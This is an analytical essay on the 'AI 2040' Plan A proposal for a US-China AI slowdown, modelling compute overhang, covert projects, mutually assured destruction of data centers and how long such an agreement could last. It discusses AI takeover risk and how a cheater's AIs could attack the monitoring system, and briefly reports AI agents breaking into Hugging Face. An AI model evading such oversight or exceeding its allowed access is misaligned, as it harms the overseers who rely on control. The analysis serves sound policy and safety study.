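Plan A is meant to cost much less than McCluskey's pause, because companies would keep building data centers and selling AI. Chip companies, which suffer badly in his model, would have more customers than ever. Today's leading AI developers would lose the most, because they would have to publish their methods. The AI 2040 team concedes that its policies would "dramatically cut AI company profits" compared with a world where governments do little.

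In the scenario, American output grows by just over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. The government shares the gains through a "citizen's dividend". According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Voters receiving these payments would have a good reason not to change the system.

Hardly anyone outside the project expects so much growth. McCluskey guesses 30 to 60% a year under the restrictions he thinks governments would really adopt, and Zvi also finds the scenario optimistic. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the mainstream view among economists is that growth will stay near 3%. Over the seven years from 2033 to 2039, these rates lead to very different economies:

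| Growth per year | Size of the economy after seven years |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2 times as large |
| 30% | 6 times as large |
| 60% | 27 times as large |
| 80% | 61 times as large |

If the economists are right, the dividend could never reach the promised size, and Plan A would lose one of its main sources of support. But the slowdown would also give up less growth, because if AI adds little at the permitted level of capability, it probably wouldn't add 80% a year at a somewhat higher level. The agreement would be hardest to defend if capped AI brought modest growth and everybody could see that more capable AI would bring much more.

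Fast economic growth also causes disputes. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. China would be unlikely to accept that, so AI 2040 also limits robot and chip production. In 2032 the United States is allowed 80 million robots, and companies pay around $200,000 for permission to add one.

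McCluskey expects the robot limits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while limits based on existing numbers would preserve it, and he sees no obvious compromise. He also fears the limits would divide Americans by party. Democrats might demand strict limits to protect jobs, and Republicans might want loose ones to create wealth. A change of party in the White House would then reopen the agreement with China. McCluskey suggests leaving robots out of the main deal and negotiating about them a year or two later.

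The dividend could add to this pressure. Because it is tied to compute, people would get more money if the country produced more chips. A candidate could offer every voter a larger payment by promising to raise the limit.

A shutdown avoids some of these quarrels, but McCluskey thinks Plan S would probably be less politically stable than Plan A because the economy would grow much more slowly. In AI 2040's account of Plan S, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning. Scientists have largely respected the cloning taboo for decades, but companies never made large profits from human cloning. McCluskey also doubts that regulators could draw an equally clear line between permitted and forbidden AI research.

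### Who would defend the limits?

McCluskey expects voters' worries about their jobs to create significant pressure for a strong pause. Those worries would probably grow as AI took over more work, and people can have them without believing in superintelligence. Communities that oppose new data centers because of noise or electricity prices would also have reason to support limits on compute, whatever they think of AI.

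However, neither group is an obvious ally of Plan A. Most Americans lose their jobs in its scenario, so anyone who supported the agreement to protect their job would be badly disappointed. The plan also needs far more data centers, although it would put new American ones in Mongolia, where China could destroy them if the deal broke down. People who want fewer data centers and less automation should prefer Plan A*, which limits chips, or a shutdown.

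Some people in the industry would support a slowdown, including the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Kokotajlo thinks that limits on companies' research budgets are more feasible than people in Washington expect, partly because some of the companies' researchers are interested. Employees who know how their company works would be useful to inspectors, and companies can't easily replace them.

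An agreement might also become easier to keep as technology improves. McCluskey cites an argument that rivals often fail to make lasting deals because a rising power can't commit to how it will act once it is stronger. China might sincerely promise in 2029 not to exploit its position in 2037, but the United States would still have no reason to trust the promise. AI systems that could monitor and enforce an agreement might solve this problem. These systems would be weak at first and much better later, so most of the political risk would fall in the first few years. A new administration in January 2033 would inherit the agreement when enforcement was still immature and the growth that is supposed to make the agreement popular had barely begun.

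Governments have no experience of sustaining an AI slowdown. In late 2026, the main initiatives are the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the UN secretary-general's appeal for a global framework. All three are about managing risks, and none limits the pace of development, so companies could comply with all of them while building superintelligence as fast as they can. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The two governments would still be several steps away from a limit on development.

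## What is left of the time gained if the agreement collapses?

A collapse can shorten the time still to come, though the years that have already passed are not lost. If companies have built up unused chips and methods during the slowdown, they can use them all at once and progress much faster than they did before the agreement.

Suppose an agreement halts progress when superintelligence is D years away, and collapses after T years. If the overhang then makes progress k times faster, developers need only D/k years to finish:

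delay gained = T − D + D/k

If superintelligence was one year away when the agreement began, the agreement lasted three years, and an overhang then made progress 25 times faster, the delay would be just over two years. Without an overhang, it would be three years. Even an enormous overhang couldn't shorten the delay by more than one year, because only one year of progress remained.

That year matters more than most, however, because it is when researchers would have the models closest to superintelligence. At 25 times the speed, they would have about two weeks with those models instead of twelve months. Similarly, a company six months ahead could normally spend up to six months on safety before its competitors caught up, but would now have one week.

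If superintelligence was further off, a collapse could even bring it forward, but only if the agreement had made the world's compute grow faster than it otherwise would have. That isn't impossible, since AI 2040 has compute growing about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, compared with roughly 2.5-fold recently. If superintelligence was five years away and the agreement collapsed after three, the formula has it arriving almost two years earlier than it would have without any agreement. This estimate is too pessimistic because it leaves out the chips companies would have added during those five years anyway.

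### From 10,000 times the compute to 600 times the speed

Tom Davidson makes the overhang his main criticism of AI 2040 in *Plan A's Problem With Dry Tinder*, whose title compares the accumulated chips to fuel for a fire. The plan pauses AI software around 2030, at the brink of an intelligence explosion, while companies keep building data centers. Davidson takes the growth rates from one of the plan's supplements, which gives them in factors of ten:

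- From 2030 to 2033, compute grows by 0.7 factors of ten a year. Over three years that is 2.1 factors of ten, or roughly 100-fold.
- It grows by another 0.7 in the following year, then by 0.1 to 0.3 a year until 2040. With the midpoint of 0.2 for six years, that adds 1.9 factors of ten, or roughly 100-fold again.

The AI Futures Project also supplies the other input, an estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The rest is multiplication:

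speedup in 2033 = 5 × 5 = 25

speedup in 2040 = 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, or about 600

The table also applies the group's best guess of 6 (range 3.5 to 8) to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Speedup for each tenfold increase in compute | Duration after a collapse in 2033 | Duration after a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2 days |
| 5 times (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
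| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The durations for 2040 are hard to take literally. Davidson has to assume that the rule still holds with 10,000 times the compute, but some steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips a company has. If such steps made up a tenth of the year's work, the explosion would take about seven weeks in 2033 and five weeks in 2040. Either is many times longer than 14 hours, but would still give governments very little time to react.

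Daniel Kokotajlo gave smaller numbers when he described the same problem to 80,000 Hours. He said a race that restarted after a broken deal might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute, which would make it 5 to 25 times faster. His estimate fits a collapse in the first few years, while Davidson's larger figure requires the data centers to keep growing until 2040.

Companies would also have an overhang of unused methods, because they would publish even the techniques that the participating countries forbid them to use. A developer that broke the agreement could look them all up and apply them immediately.

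More developers could also do this each year. If the world has 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030, anyone who controls 0.01% of it has as much as the whole world had when the pause began. Davidson expects this to make the pause unstable. If a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, every government that suspected such a project would be tempted to start its own first.

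The harm done by the extra speed depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the agreement. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 45% without the plan and 10% if the plan holds, and the plan has an even chance of holding. The plan then reduces the overall risk unless a collapse leads to takeover more than 80% of the time. If the risk is only 10% without the plan and 2% if it holds, with the same even chance, the plan increases the overall risk once the risk after a collapse exceeds 18%. The overhang is therefore a much stronger objection for people who are fairly optimistic about AI. Davidson adds that without a deal, a shortage of compute might prevent an intelligence explosion, so the plan's extra chips could cause the explosion it is meant to prevent.

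On the other hand, developers would know more about alignment after several years of agreement than they did in 2030, and a fast intelligence explosion may be safer than a slow one if it starts with better alignment methods. The added knowledge would help much more if the agreement collapses in 2039, after years of research by top-expert-level AI, than if it collapses in 2033.

### Data centers that a rival can destroy

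The AI 2040 team knew about the overhang before publishing, partly because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States and China each threaten to destroy the other's new data centers. China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. The chips would also need a steady supply of encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. If China discovered that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centers in Mongolia, and the United States could do the same to China.

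80,000 Hours explains that the sites are in third countries so that a government can destroy them without bloodshed or starting a world war. Each country would also keep in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, as much compute as it had before the deal. If everything worked, a collapse would return both countries to about the compute they had in 2030, and whatever remained of the last year of progress would again take months.

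Some people have mocked the locations. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that Mongolia's whole power grid supplies only about 2 gigawatts, and an author replied that companies would build new power plants along with the data centers. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if China chose Canada because it is an easy target for the United States. Zvi doesn't think this is one of the harder parts of the plan, provided Canada gets enough money.

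### Would they notice, and could they strike in time?

Davidson has more serious doubts about whether the destruction would come soon enough. If inspectors needed several days to confirm a violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it were only half finished, the cheater could have been copying its model's weights and new algorithms elsewhere all along, and would still have them after losing the data centers.

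A cheater could also use millions of AIs as capable as human experts to attack the monitoring system. Davidson suggests that developers everywhere train their AIs to refuse to look for flaws in the system. He admits that this is tricky, because the people who maintain the system need AIs to find the same flaws so they can fix them.

One commenter on the website of Forethought, the research group that published Davidson's article, thinks that good enough verification of compute would solve most of these problems. That may be true in the early 2030s. But by Davidson's figures, inspectors would have about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so verification would have to become far faster to stay as useful.

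Governments would also have to strike quickly. The cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt its rival's military and fly in troops to defend the data centers. Davidson proposes keeping each country's forces out of the region where its data centers are. That would help with two countries but would work less well with three. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then not stop a European project alone, and Europe and China might cheat together.

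### Would they choose to strike?

Davidson worries most that governments would be able to destroy the data centers but decide not to. Under nuclear deterrence, a country holds back because it knows its enemy would retaliate. The same logic would discourage China from destroying American data centers, since the United States would then destroy China's. The plan works only if China is willing to lose its own data centers to stop the United States.

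A strike would also lower China's chance of winning. In 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but after mutual destruction each country would have only the compute in its cold storage, where China has a tenth as much as the United States. The United States would also have a head start from its cheating. So China would strike only if its leaders still firmly believed that a fast intelligence explosion was likely to end in a takeover by AI. If they hesitated for a few days, a strike might come too late.

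AI 2040 puts factories and robots, as well as data centers, in zones that the rival can destroy. A cheater that kept its chip factories could quickly replace its lost data centers, and one that kept its robots could quickly replace the factories. By the late 2030s, factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson finds it hard to believe that a government would go through with this.

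A critic of the AI Futures Project, the blogger 1a3orn, adds that nobody would be sure when to strike. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it, but the evidence of a forbidden intelligence explosion would be more like a report from a panel of experts who often disagree. A government might also destroy the data centers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, China might do it because its economy depended less on chips and would suffer less, or an unstable American president might do it on impulse. Leaders who foresaw this might never agree to leave their economies vulnerable to a rival's attack.

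The AI 2040 team called the criticisms by Davidson and 1a3orn constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. It replied to 1a3orn that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one. Greenblatt argues that the plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation" and that verification and transparency would achieve a lot on their own. These replies defend the plan as better than nothing, but they don't explain why a president would destroy most of two economies over a suspicion, and without that threat the growing stock of chips is a liability.

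Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb data centers as soon as they detected a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but also more dangerous. If two countries each had a system with a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, there would be an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a decade. The proposal would also require people to trust AI with weapons long before 2040, when that might become reasonable according to the plan.

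### What if the chips stop growing instead?

Davidson leans toward reversing the plan, at least at first. Governments would ban new AI chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms, much as in Plan A*. With no overhang of chips, an intelligence explosion after a collapse would be about as fast as it would have been in 2030. Such a slowdown could also last longer than the pause in Gan's model, because compute wouldn't grow and make cheating faster every year.

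Having fewer chips might be worse for alignment, however. Developers with plenty of chips can make AI more capable by running very large models that reason in readable text, but those with few may have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. Davidson thinks researchers will need to learn to align such systems eventually, so the choice is whether they start with a very capable AI to help them and a large overhang, or with a weaker AI and almost no overhang.

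The approach also helps covert projects, which would gain from every leaked algorithm. Davidson would slow the leaks with better security and favor algorithms that work only on huge numbers of chips. Developers could also design their software and hardware for each other, so that stolen software would run very inefficiently on a covert project's chips.

He argues for starting with algorithms because it is easier to change course. If better algorithms turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more chips instead. If they began with chips and then found that they couldn't verify or enforce the deal, they would have to demolish hugely valuable data centers. This is a good argument about chips, but nobody can take back a leaked algorithm either, so starting with algorithms makes it easier to change course only if security is very good from the beginning.

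The same reader on Forethought's website objects that progress in algorithms is less predictable and harder to regulate, since someone might discover a method that learns from much less data. A defender of AI 2040, in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks such sudden jumps are rare, at least for methods that need far less compute than frontier AI uses. If so, Davidson's alternative is safer than the objection suggests. But regulators would still have to decide which new methods to allow, and nearly all of the slowdown would depend on those decisions.

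### Taking the chip industry apart

The commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who proposed dismantling the chip industry would also have governments disperse its engineering teams, so that their practical knowledge disappears along with the chips, factories and machines.

If rebuilding then took the 10 to 20 years the commenter expects, most of the delay would come after the agreement ended. An agreement that collapsed after three years would still delay superintelligence by more than a decade.

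The lower end of the range seems more plausible. According to another commenter, a Chinese state fund spent around $20 billion between 2014 and 2019 on an older generation of chipmaking technology. The same commenter thinks building the newest machines would take nearly a decade, even with experienced employees, access to existing suppliers and government support. Rebuilding should be easier than inventing, though, because engineers would know that the machines work and somebody would probably have kept the plans. The commenter would therefore destroy the older machines too, which would return chipmaking to roughly its 2005 level and affect every kind of computer.

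One AI 2040 author worries about a covert project with 100,000 chips. By 2040 it might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be only a few years from fully automating AI research, while negotiations over a safe restart dragged on. The author also said it wasn't obvious how such a world would turn out. The AI Futures Project's own rule implies slower progress. A project with 100,000 H100e has about 1/150 of the 15 million that a leading company might have had, so it would need 49 years to make a year of ordinary progress, or 15 years at the fast end of the range. Newer chips would shorten these times, but wear would lengthen them if chips last only about five years.

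The commenter replied that even a successful covert project would be less dangerous in a world without data centers and robots. Its AI would have to build an army and an industry from nothing, and other countries would see the construction and bomb it. Under AI 2040, a secretly built AI could seize some of the world's enormous computing clusters and robot factories. The reply is strong unless the AI is so capable that it doesn't need existing industry.

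A better objection is that researchers would accomplish less, as in any shutdown. Dismantling the industry gains the most calendar time, but people rather than AI systems would have to do most of the alignment research.

| Approach | Time to superintelligence after a collapse | Effect on covert projects |
|---|---|---|
| Add chips and be ready to destroy them (AI 2040) | Up to a year if rivals destroy the new chips, days or weeks if they don't | New data centers don't help them, but published methods do |
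| Hold compute still and improve algorithms slowly | Up to a year | They gain from every method that leaks |
| Dismantle the chip industry | 10 to 20 years | They can't replace worn-out chips, but a small stock matters more |

### Who would be ahead?

If the agreement collapsed, China would progress at closer to the American pace than it would have before the deal. With a tenth of the American compute before the deal, China would progress five times more slowly than the United States if each worked alone, by the fivefold rule. In 2040, it would have more than half as much compute as the United States and access to all the same published algorithms, so it would progress only about 1.5 times more slowly.

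If both countries destroyed each other's new data centers, China would fall back to a tenth of the American compute. It would still know the best algorithms and probably how to make the best chips, and it has more industry to rebuild with. Davidson thinks China could plausibly come out dominant, and fears that this would lead to a global dictator. He still believes the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

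The change would also affect how long the agreement lasts. An American president who expected it to fail eventually would have a reason to leave early, while the United States still had most of the compute. Such a president would want to stay only if they feared the race itself more than losing it.

Other countries would gain an even larger share of compute than China, so a race in 2040 could have many more contestants than one in 2030. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement said that dozens of laboratories might then be able to create superintelligence, where now Anthropic might. An author denied that the pause would use up the American lead, arguing that by 2040 countries would be confident that nobody had a covert project. This reply addresses cheating during the agreement, but the commenter was asking what happens after it ends.

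### What outlasts the agreement

Published safety research would remain available however the agreement collapsed. Under AI 2040, every developer would have the same alignment methods, including companies that had never employed a safety researcher. They would also have the same dangerous methods, and in a race they might skip any safety measure that took more than a few days. The results that last longest would therefore be techniques that add little time or cost to training, since even a company in a hurry could use them.

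National laws could survive too. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he partly regrets writing a scenario without serious domestic regulation before the deal with China. Limits that Congress had passed for its own reasons wouldn't automatically lapse with a treaty, although a government that wanted to race could repeal them.

Inspectors would keep their experience, but their records would go out of date quickly. If compute grew 2.5-fold in the year after they left, 60% of the total would be in chips they had never counted. The monitoring equipment would be more useful than the records, because governments that changed their minds soon after a collapse might only have to switch it back on.

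## How do the separate limits combine into one estimate?

A slowdown ends when it reaches the first of its limits. An agreement that could last fifteen years politically will last only six if a covert project finishes in year six. The expected length is therefore shorter than any single limit suggests.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement has a 10% chance of political collapse each year. It survives one year with probability 0.9, two years with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and so on:

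chance of surviving t years = 0.9ᵗ

The chance of surviving ten years is 35%. The median life, by which half of such agreements would have ended, is 6.6 years.

If there is also a 3% chance each year that a covert project succeeds and ends the agreement, the agreement's chance of surviving a year falls to 0.9 × 0.97, or about 87%. Its chance of lasting ten years falls to 26%, and its median duration falls to 5.1 years. The table repeats the calculation for a more stable and a less stable agreement.

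| Yearly chance of political collapse | Lasts ten years, politics only | Lasts ten years, with the covert risk | Median life, politics only | Median life, with the covert risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 44% | 13.5 years | 8.5 years |
| 10% | 35% | 26% | 6.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 20% | 11% | 8% | 3.1 years | 2.7 years |

The same covert risk shortens the stable agreement's median life by five years but the shaky one's by less than five months. Better inspections therefore add more time when the politics are already stable. Countries outside the agreement would add another yearly risk and shorten every estimate.

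The AI Futures Project's estimates are more optimistic than the middle row. It estimates about a 48% chance that its agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, and about a 10% chance that a covert project will reach top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040. If those risks are independent, the agreement has about a 47% chance of surviving ten years intact and a median life of about nine years.

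These figures understate what alignment researchers would lose, because the most useful years come last. In AI 2040, top-expert-level AI arrives about six years into the agreement, and researchers then have five years to work with it. With yearly risks of 10% and 3%, the agreement has a 44% chance of lasting those first six years. On average, researchers would get 1.6 of the five years with top-expert-level AI.

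### Yearly risks and deadlines

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers three limits on how long a slowdown could last: a collapse of the deal, a covert project and cheaper technology. Each seems to allow a decade or more on its own, but together they may allow less than ten years.

If each of three independent limits has a median of ten years and is equally likely to end the slowdown in any year, their combined median is 3.3 years. If each is instead certain to end it between the eighth and twelfth years, the combined median is almost nine years.

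Political collapse is more like the first kind, since a war or an election can end an agreement in its second year. A covert project is more like the second, because it can't succeed until it has done the research. If all the covert risk in the main example fell in the ninth and tenth years, the chance of lasting ten years would still be 26%. But the median life would rise back to 6.6 years, because half of the agreements would have collapsed before a covert project could finish.

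The political risk would also change over time. It might fall as inspectors gain experience and the two governments learn to trust the system. Or it might rise as better algorithms let fewer chips do more and fear of AI fades. Two invented agreements show how much this matters:

- The first has a 20% yearly risk for three years, then 5% for seven.
- The second has a 5% yearly risk for seven years, then 20% for three.

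Both have a 36% chance of lasting ten years, but that figure alone doesn't show how much they differ. The first has a median duration of 3.5 years and the second 8.5 years. The second is also much more likely to reach the sixth year, when top-expert-level AI would arrive (74% versus 44%).

An agreement can also come to look safer even if its yearly risk of collapse never changes. Suppose that at the signing, the yearly risk seems equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The agreement then has a 55% chance of surviving its first five years. If it does, the risk is probably the lower one, which raises the chance of surviving another five years to 64%. Governments could reasonably become more confident after a few quiet years, as long as they remember that the technical limits may be weakening in the meantime.

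### Suspicion can end a deal too

Multiplying the two survival chances assumes that political collapse and covert success are independent. In the main example, the agreement has a 65% chance of collapsing politically within ten years, and covert projects have a 26% chance of succeeding in that time. The agreement's chance of lasting the decade would be 35% if covert projects succeeded only where it would have collapsed anyway, and 9% if they succeeded only where it would otherwise have held. Multiplying gives the 26% in the table, which lies between these extremes.

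The limits probably overlap somewhat. A government that lets its inspectors lose access makes both a covert project and a political crisis more likely. A covert project can also cause a political crisis, even if it never builds anything dangerous.

The AI Futures Project says cheating wouldn't be worthwhile in its scenario because a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of winning. A reader objects that China might see slowing America down as a goal in itself, in which case signing the deal and cheating would benefit China even if the covert project failed. This is a good reason not to treat a low chance of success as evidence that nobody will try. Most covert projects with those odds would fail, and some would be discovered and wreck the agreement.

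False accusations could do the same damage, since evidence of a breach would be unclear, as 1a3orn expects. Suppose each year there is a 5% chance of a serious accusation, true or false, and a third of accusations end the agreement. If the original 10% didn't already include this, the chance of lasting ten years would fall from 26% to 22%, and the median life to 4.5 years. Inspectors who can quickly prove that a suspicious site is innocent might help as much as inspectors who catch cheaters.

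### Most of the risk comes before the signing

All these figures assume that the countries have already made an agreement. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A at 18%, according to Lawfare. He had raised it from 15% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and lowered the chance of Plan D, the default race, from 30% to 20%. Greenblatt had earlier put the chance of a strong international agreement at 5%.

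To get an unconditional estimate, multiply the chance of an agreement by its chance of lasting:

| Chance of an agreement | Chance of a slowdown that lasts ten years | Average length, counting no agreement as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | about 3 months |
| 18% | 4.6% | about 1 year |
| 100% (the agreement already exists) | 26% | 5.5 years |

The last column assumes that the agreement ends after ten years even if nothing goes wrong. The median length in the first two rows is zero because in most cases the countries never make an agreement. Someone who reads that a slowdown has "a median life of five years" could expect it to last five years, even though the most likely outcome under the same assumptions is no slowdown of this kind.

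The unconditional figures can also mislead, because they count only agreements like Plan A and leave out shutdowns and shorter slowdowns by the United States alone. A company deciding whether to expect a slowdown needs the unconditional estimate, but it is little help in judging whether an agreement is well designed, so a diplomat choosing between two inspection systems needs the conditional one.

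The two parts aren't independent either. Countries are most likely to sign when their leaders are badly frightened, so the agreements that get signed may start with unusually strong support. Estimates that condition on a competent American government, as AI 2040 does, describe only the better-run ones.

### Why the starting date matters so much

Thomas Larsen, who led the work on AI 2040, thinks covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts deep in an intelligence explosion, when AI has already automated coding or gone further. The deal in the scenario starts about a year before that point. Larsen thinks things look very good with that timing, and even better if the deal starts significantly earlier.

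A covert project only has to do the work that remains when the countries stop. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a project with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute works 14 times more slowly than the company. Each month the countries wait before stopping therefore takes 14 months off the time the covert project needs.

The next table assumes that somebody does try to cheat. It keeps the 10% yearly chance of political collapse and adds a 10% yearly chance that inspectors find the project. It also assumes, generously, that the agreement survives the discovery.

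| Ordinary progress left when the deal starts | Time the covert project needs | Chance it finishes undetected within ten years | Chance the slowdown lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28 years | 0% | 35% |
| 1 year | 14 years | 0% | 35% |
| 6 months | 7 years | 48% | 18% |
| 3 months | 3.5 years | 69% | 11% |

Starting the slowdown more than a year before superintelligence adds nothing in this table, but only because the 14-fold figure leaves a wide margin. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a weaker rule, guessing that ten times less compute makes research about three times slower. By that rule, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would be only five times slower. With one year of progress left, it would need about five years, and the slowdown's chance of lasting ten years would fall to 14%. The countries would have to start two years before superintelligence to get the protection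 the table shows for starting one year before.

Larsen acknowledges that waiting has one advantage, since leaders become more willing to take drastic action as AI affects more of the world. But if the countries started with six months of progress left instead of a year, the chance of a ten-year slowdown would roughly halve, from 35% to 18%. Waiting would make sense only if it nearly doubled the chance of getting an agreement. A frightening accident could raise the chance that much, but nobody can count on one happening. Larsen wants people to press the Trump administration for a deal and also prepare to persuade the next administration.

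### How fast is the window closing?

The progress left at the signing depends on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized Anthropic's analysis of this question. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and how the company framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Such a speedup would use up the period in which Larsen wants the deal to start. For example, if research doubled in speed at the end of 2026, a president who took office in January 2029 would inherit more than four years' worth of progress at the old speed, instead of about two.

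The amount of code AI writes doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, modeled the speed-up at Anthropic from its figures for the second quarter of 2026, and some of his colleagues disagree with the result. In a simple example from the discussion of his model, half of the work isn't coding and AI can't speed that half up, so even instant coding can at most double the output.

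Forecasts of the deadline have shifted several times. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project found that AI coding agents had progressed faster than it expected. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and he revised this to every four months. He also lowered the task length at which he expects AI to automate coding, from three years of human work to one year. At the four-month rate, lowering the task length alone brings the date forward by about six months.

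Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median AI timeline was 2028 when AI 2027 came out, rose to 2030 in late 2025, and had returned to about 2028 by August 2026. Larsen's median for superintelligence was 2030. The experts behind the plan therefore can't say whether a deal in 2029 would start before, during or after the dangerous period.

### Which assumptions change the answer most?

The last table starts from an 18% chance of an agreement, a 10% yearly chance of political collapse and a 3% yearly chance of covert success, which together give a 4.6% chance of a ten-year slowdown. It then changes one assumption at a time. In the two rows where someone is certain to cheat, the covert project's speed and the chance of detection replace the 3% yearly chance of covert success.

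| Assumption | Unfavorable value | Favorable value | Chance of a ten-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of political collapse | 20% | 5% | 1.4% to 7.9% |
| Chance that countries make an agreement | 5% | 20% | 1.3% to 5.1% |
| Progress left at the start, if somebody cheats | 3 months | 1 year | 1.9% to 6.3% |
| How much ten times less compute slows research, if somebody cheats with a year left | 3 times | 6 times | 2.6% to 6.3% |
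| Yearly chance of covert success | 5% | 1% | 3.8% to 5.7% |

The order of the rows depends on the ranges used. The second row uses the AI 2040 team's range for the chance of something like Plan A, but the political range is only illustrative, and a narrower one would move politics down the list. The starting date matters more than its third place suggests because it also affects other rows. An early deal requires leaders to act on weaker evidence, which makes an agreement less likely. Leaders who sign with less fear may also be quicker to leave.

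The AI 2040 team has published ranges for some of its inputs, including the effect of compute on research speed. Varying that input alone can change the covert project's 14 years to anything from 6 to 22. The team has also invited others to write versions of the scenario with different main assumptions. A version where the deal starts a year late would be especially useful, since Kokotajlo already considers 2030 a rather late date for superintelligence.
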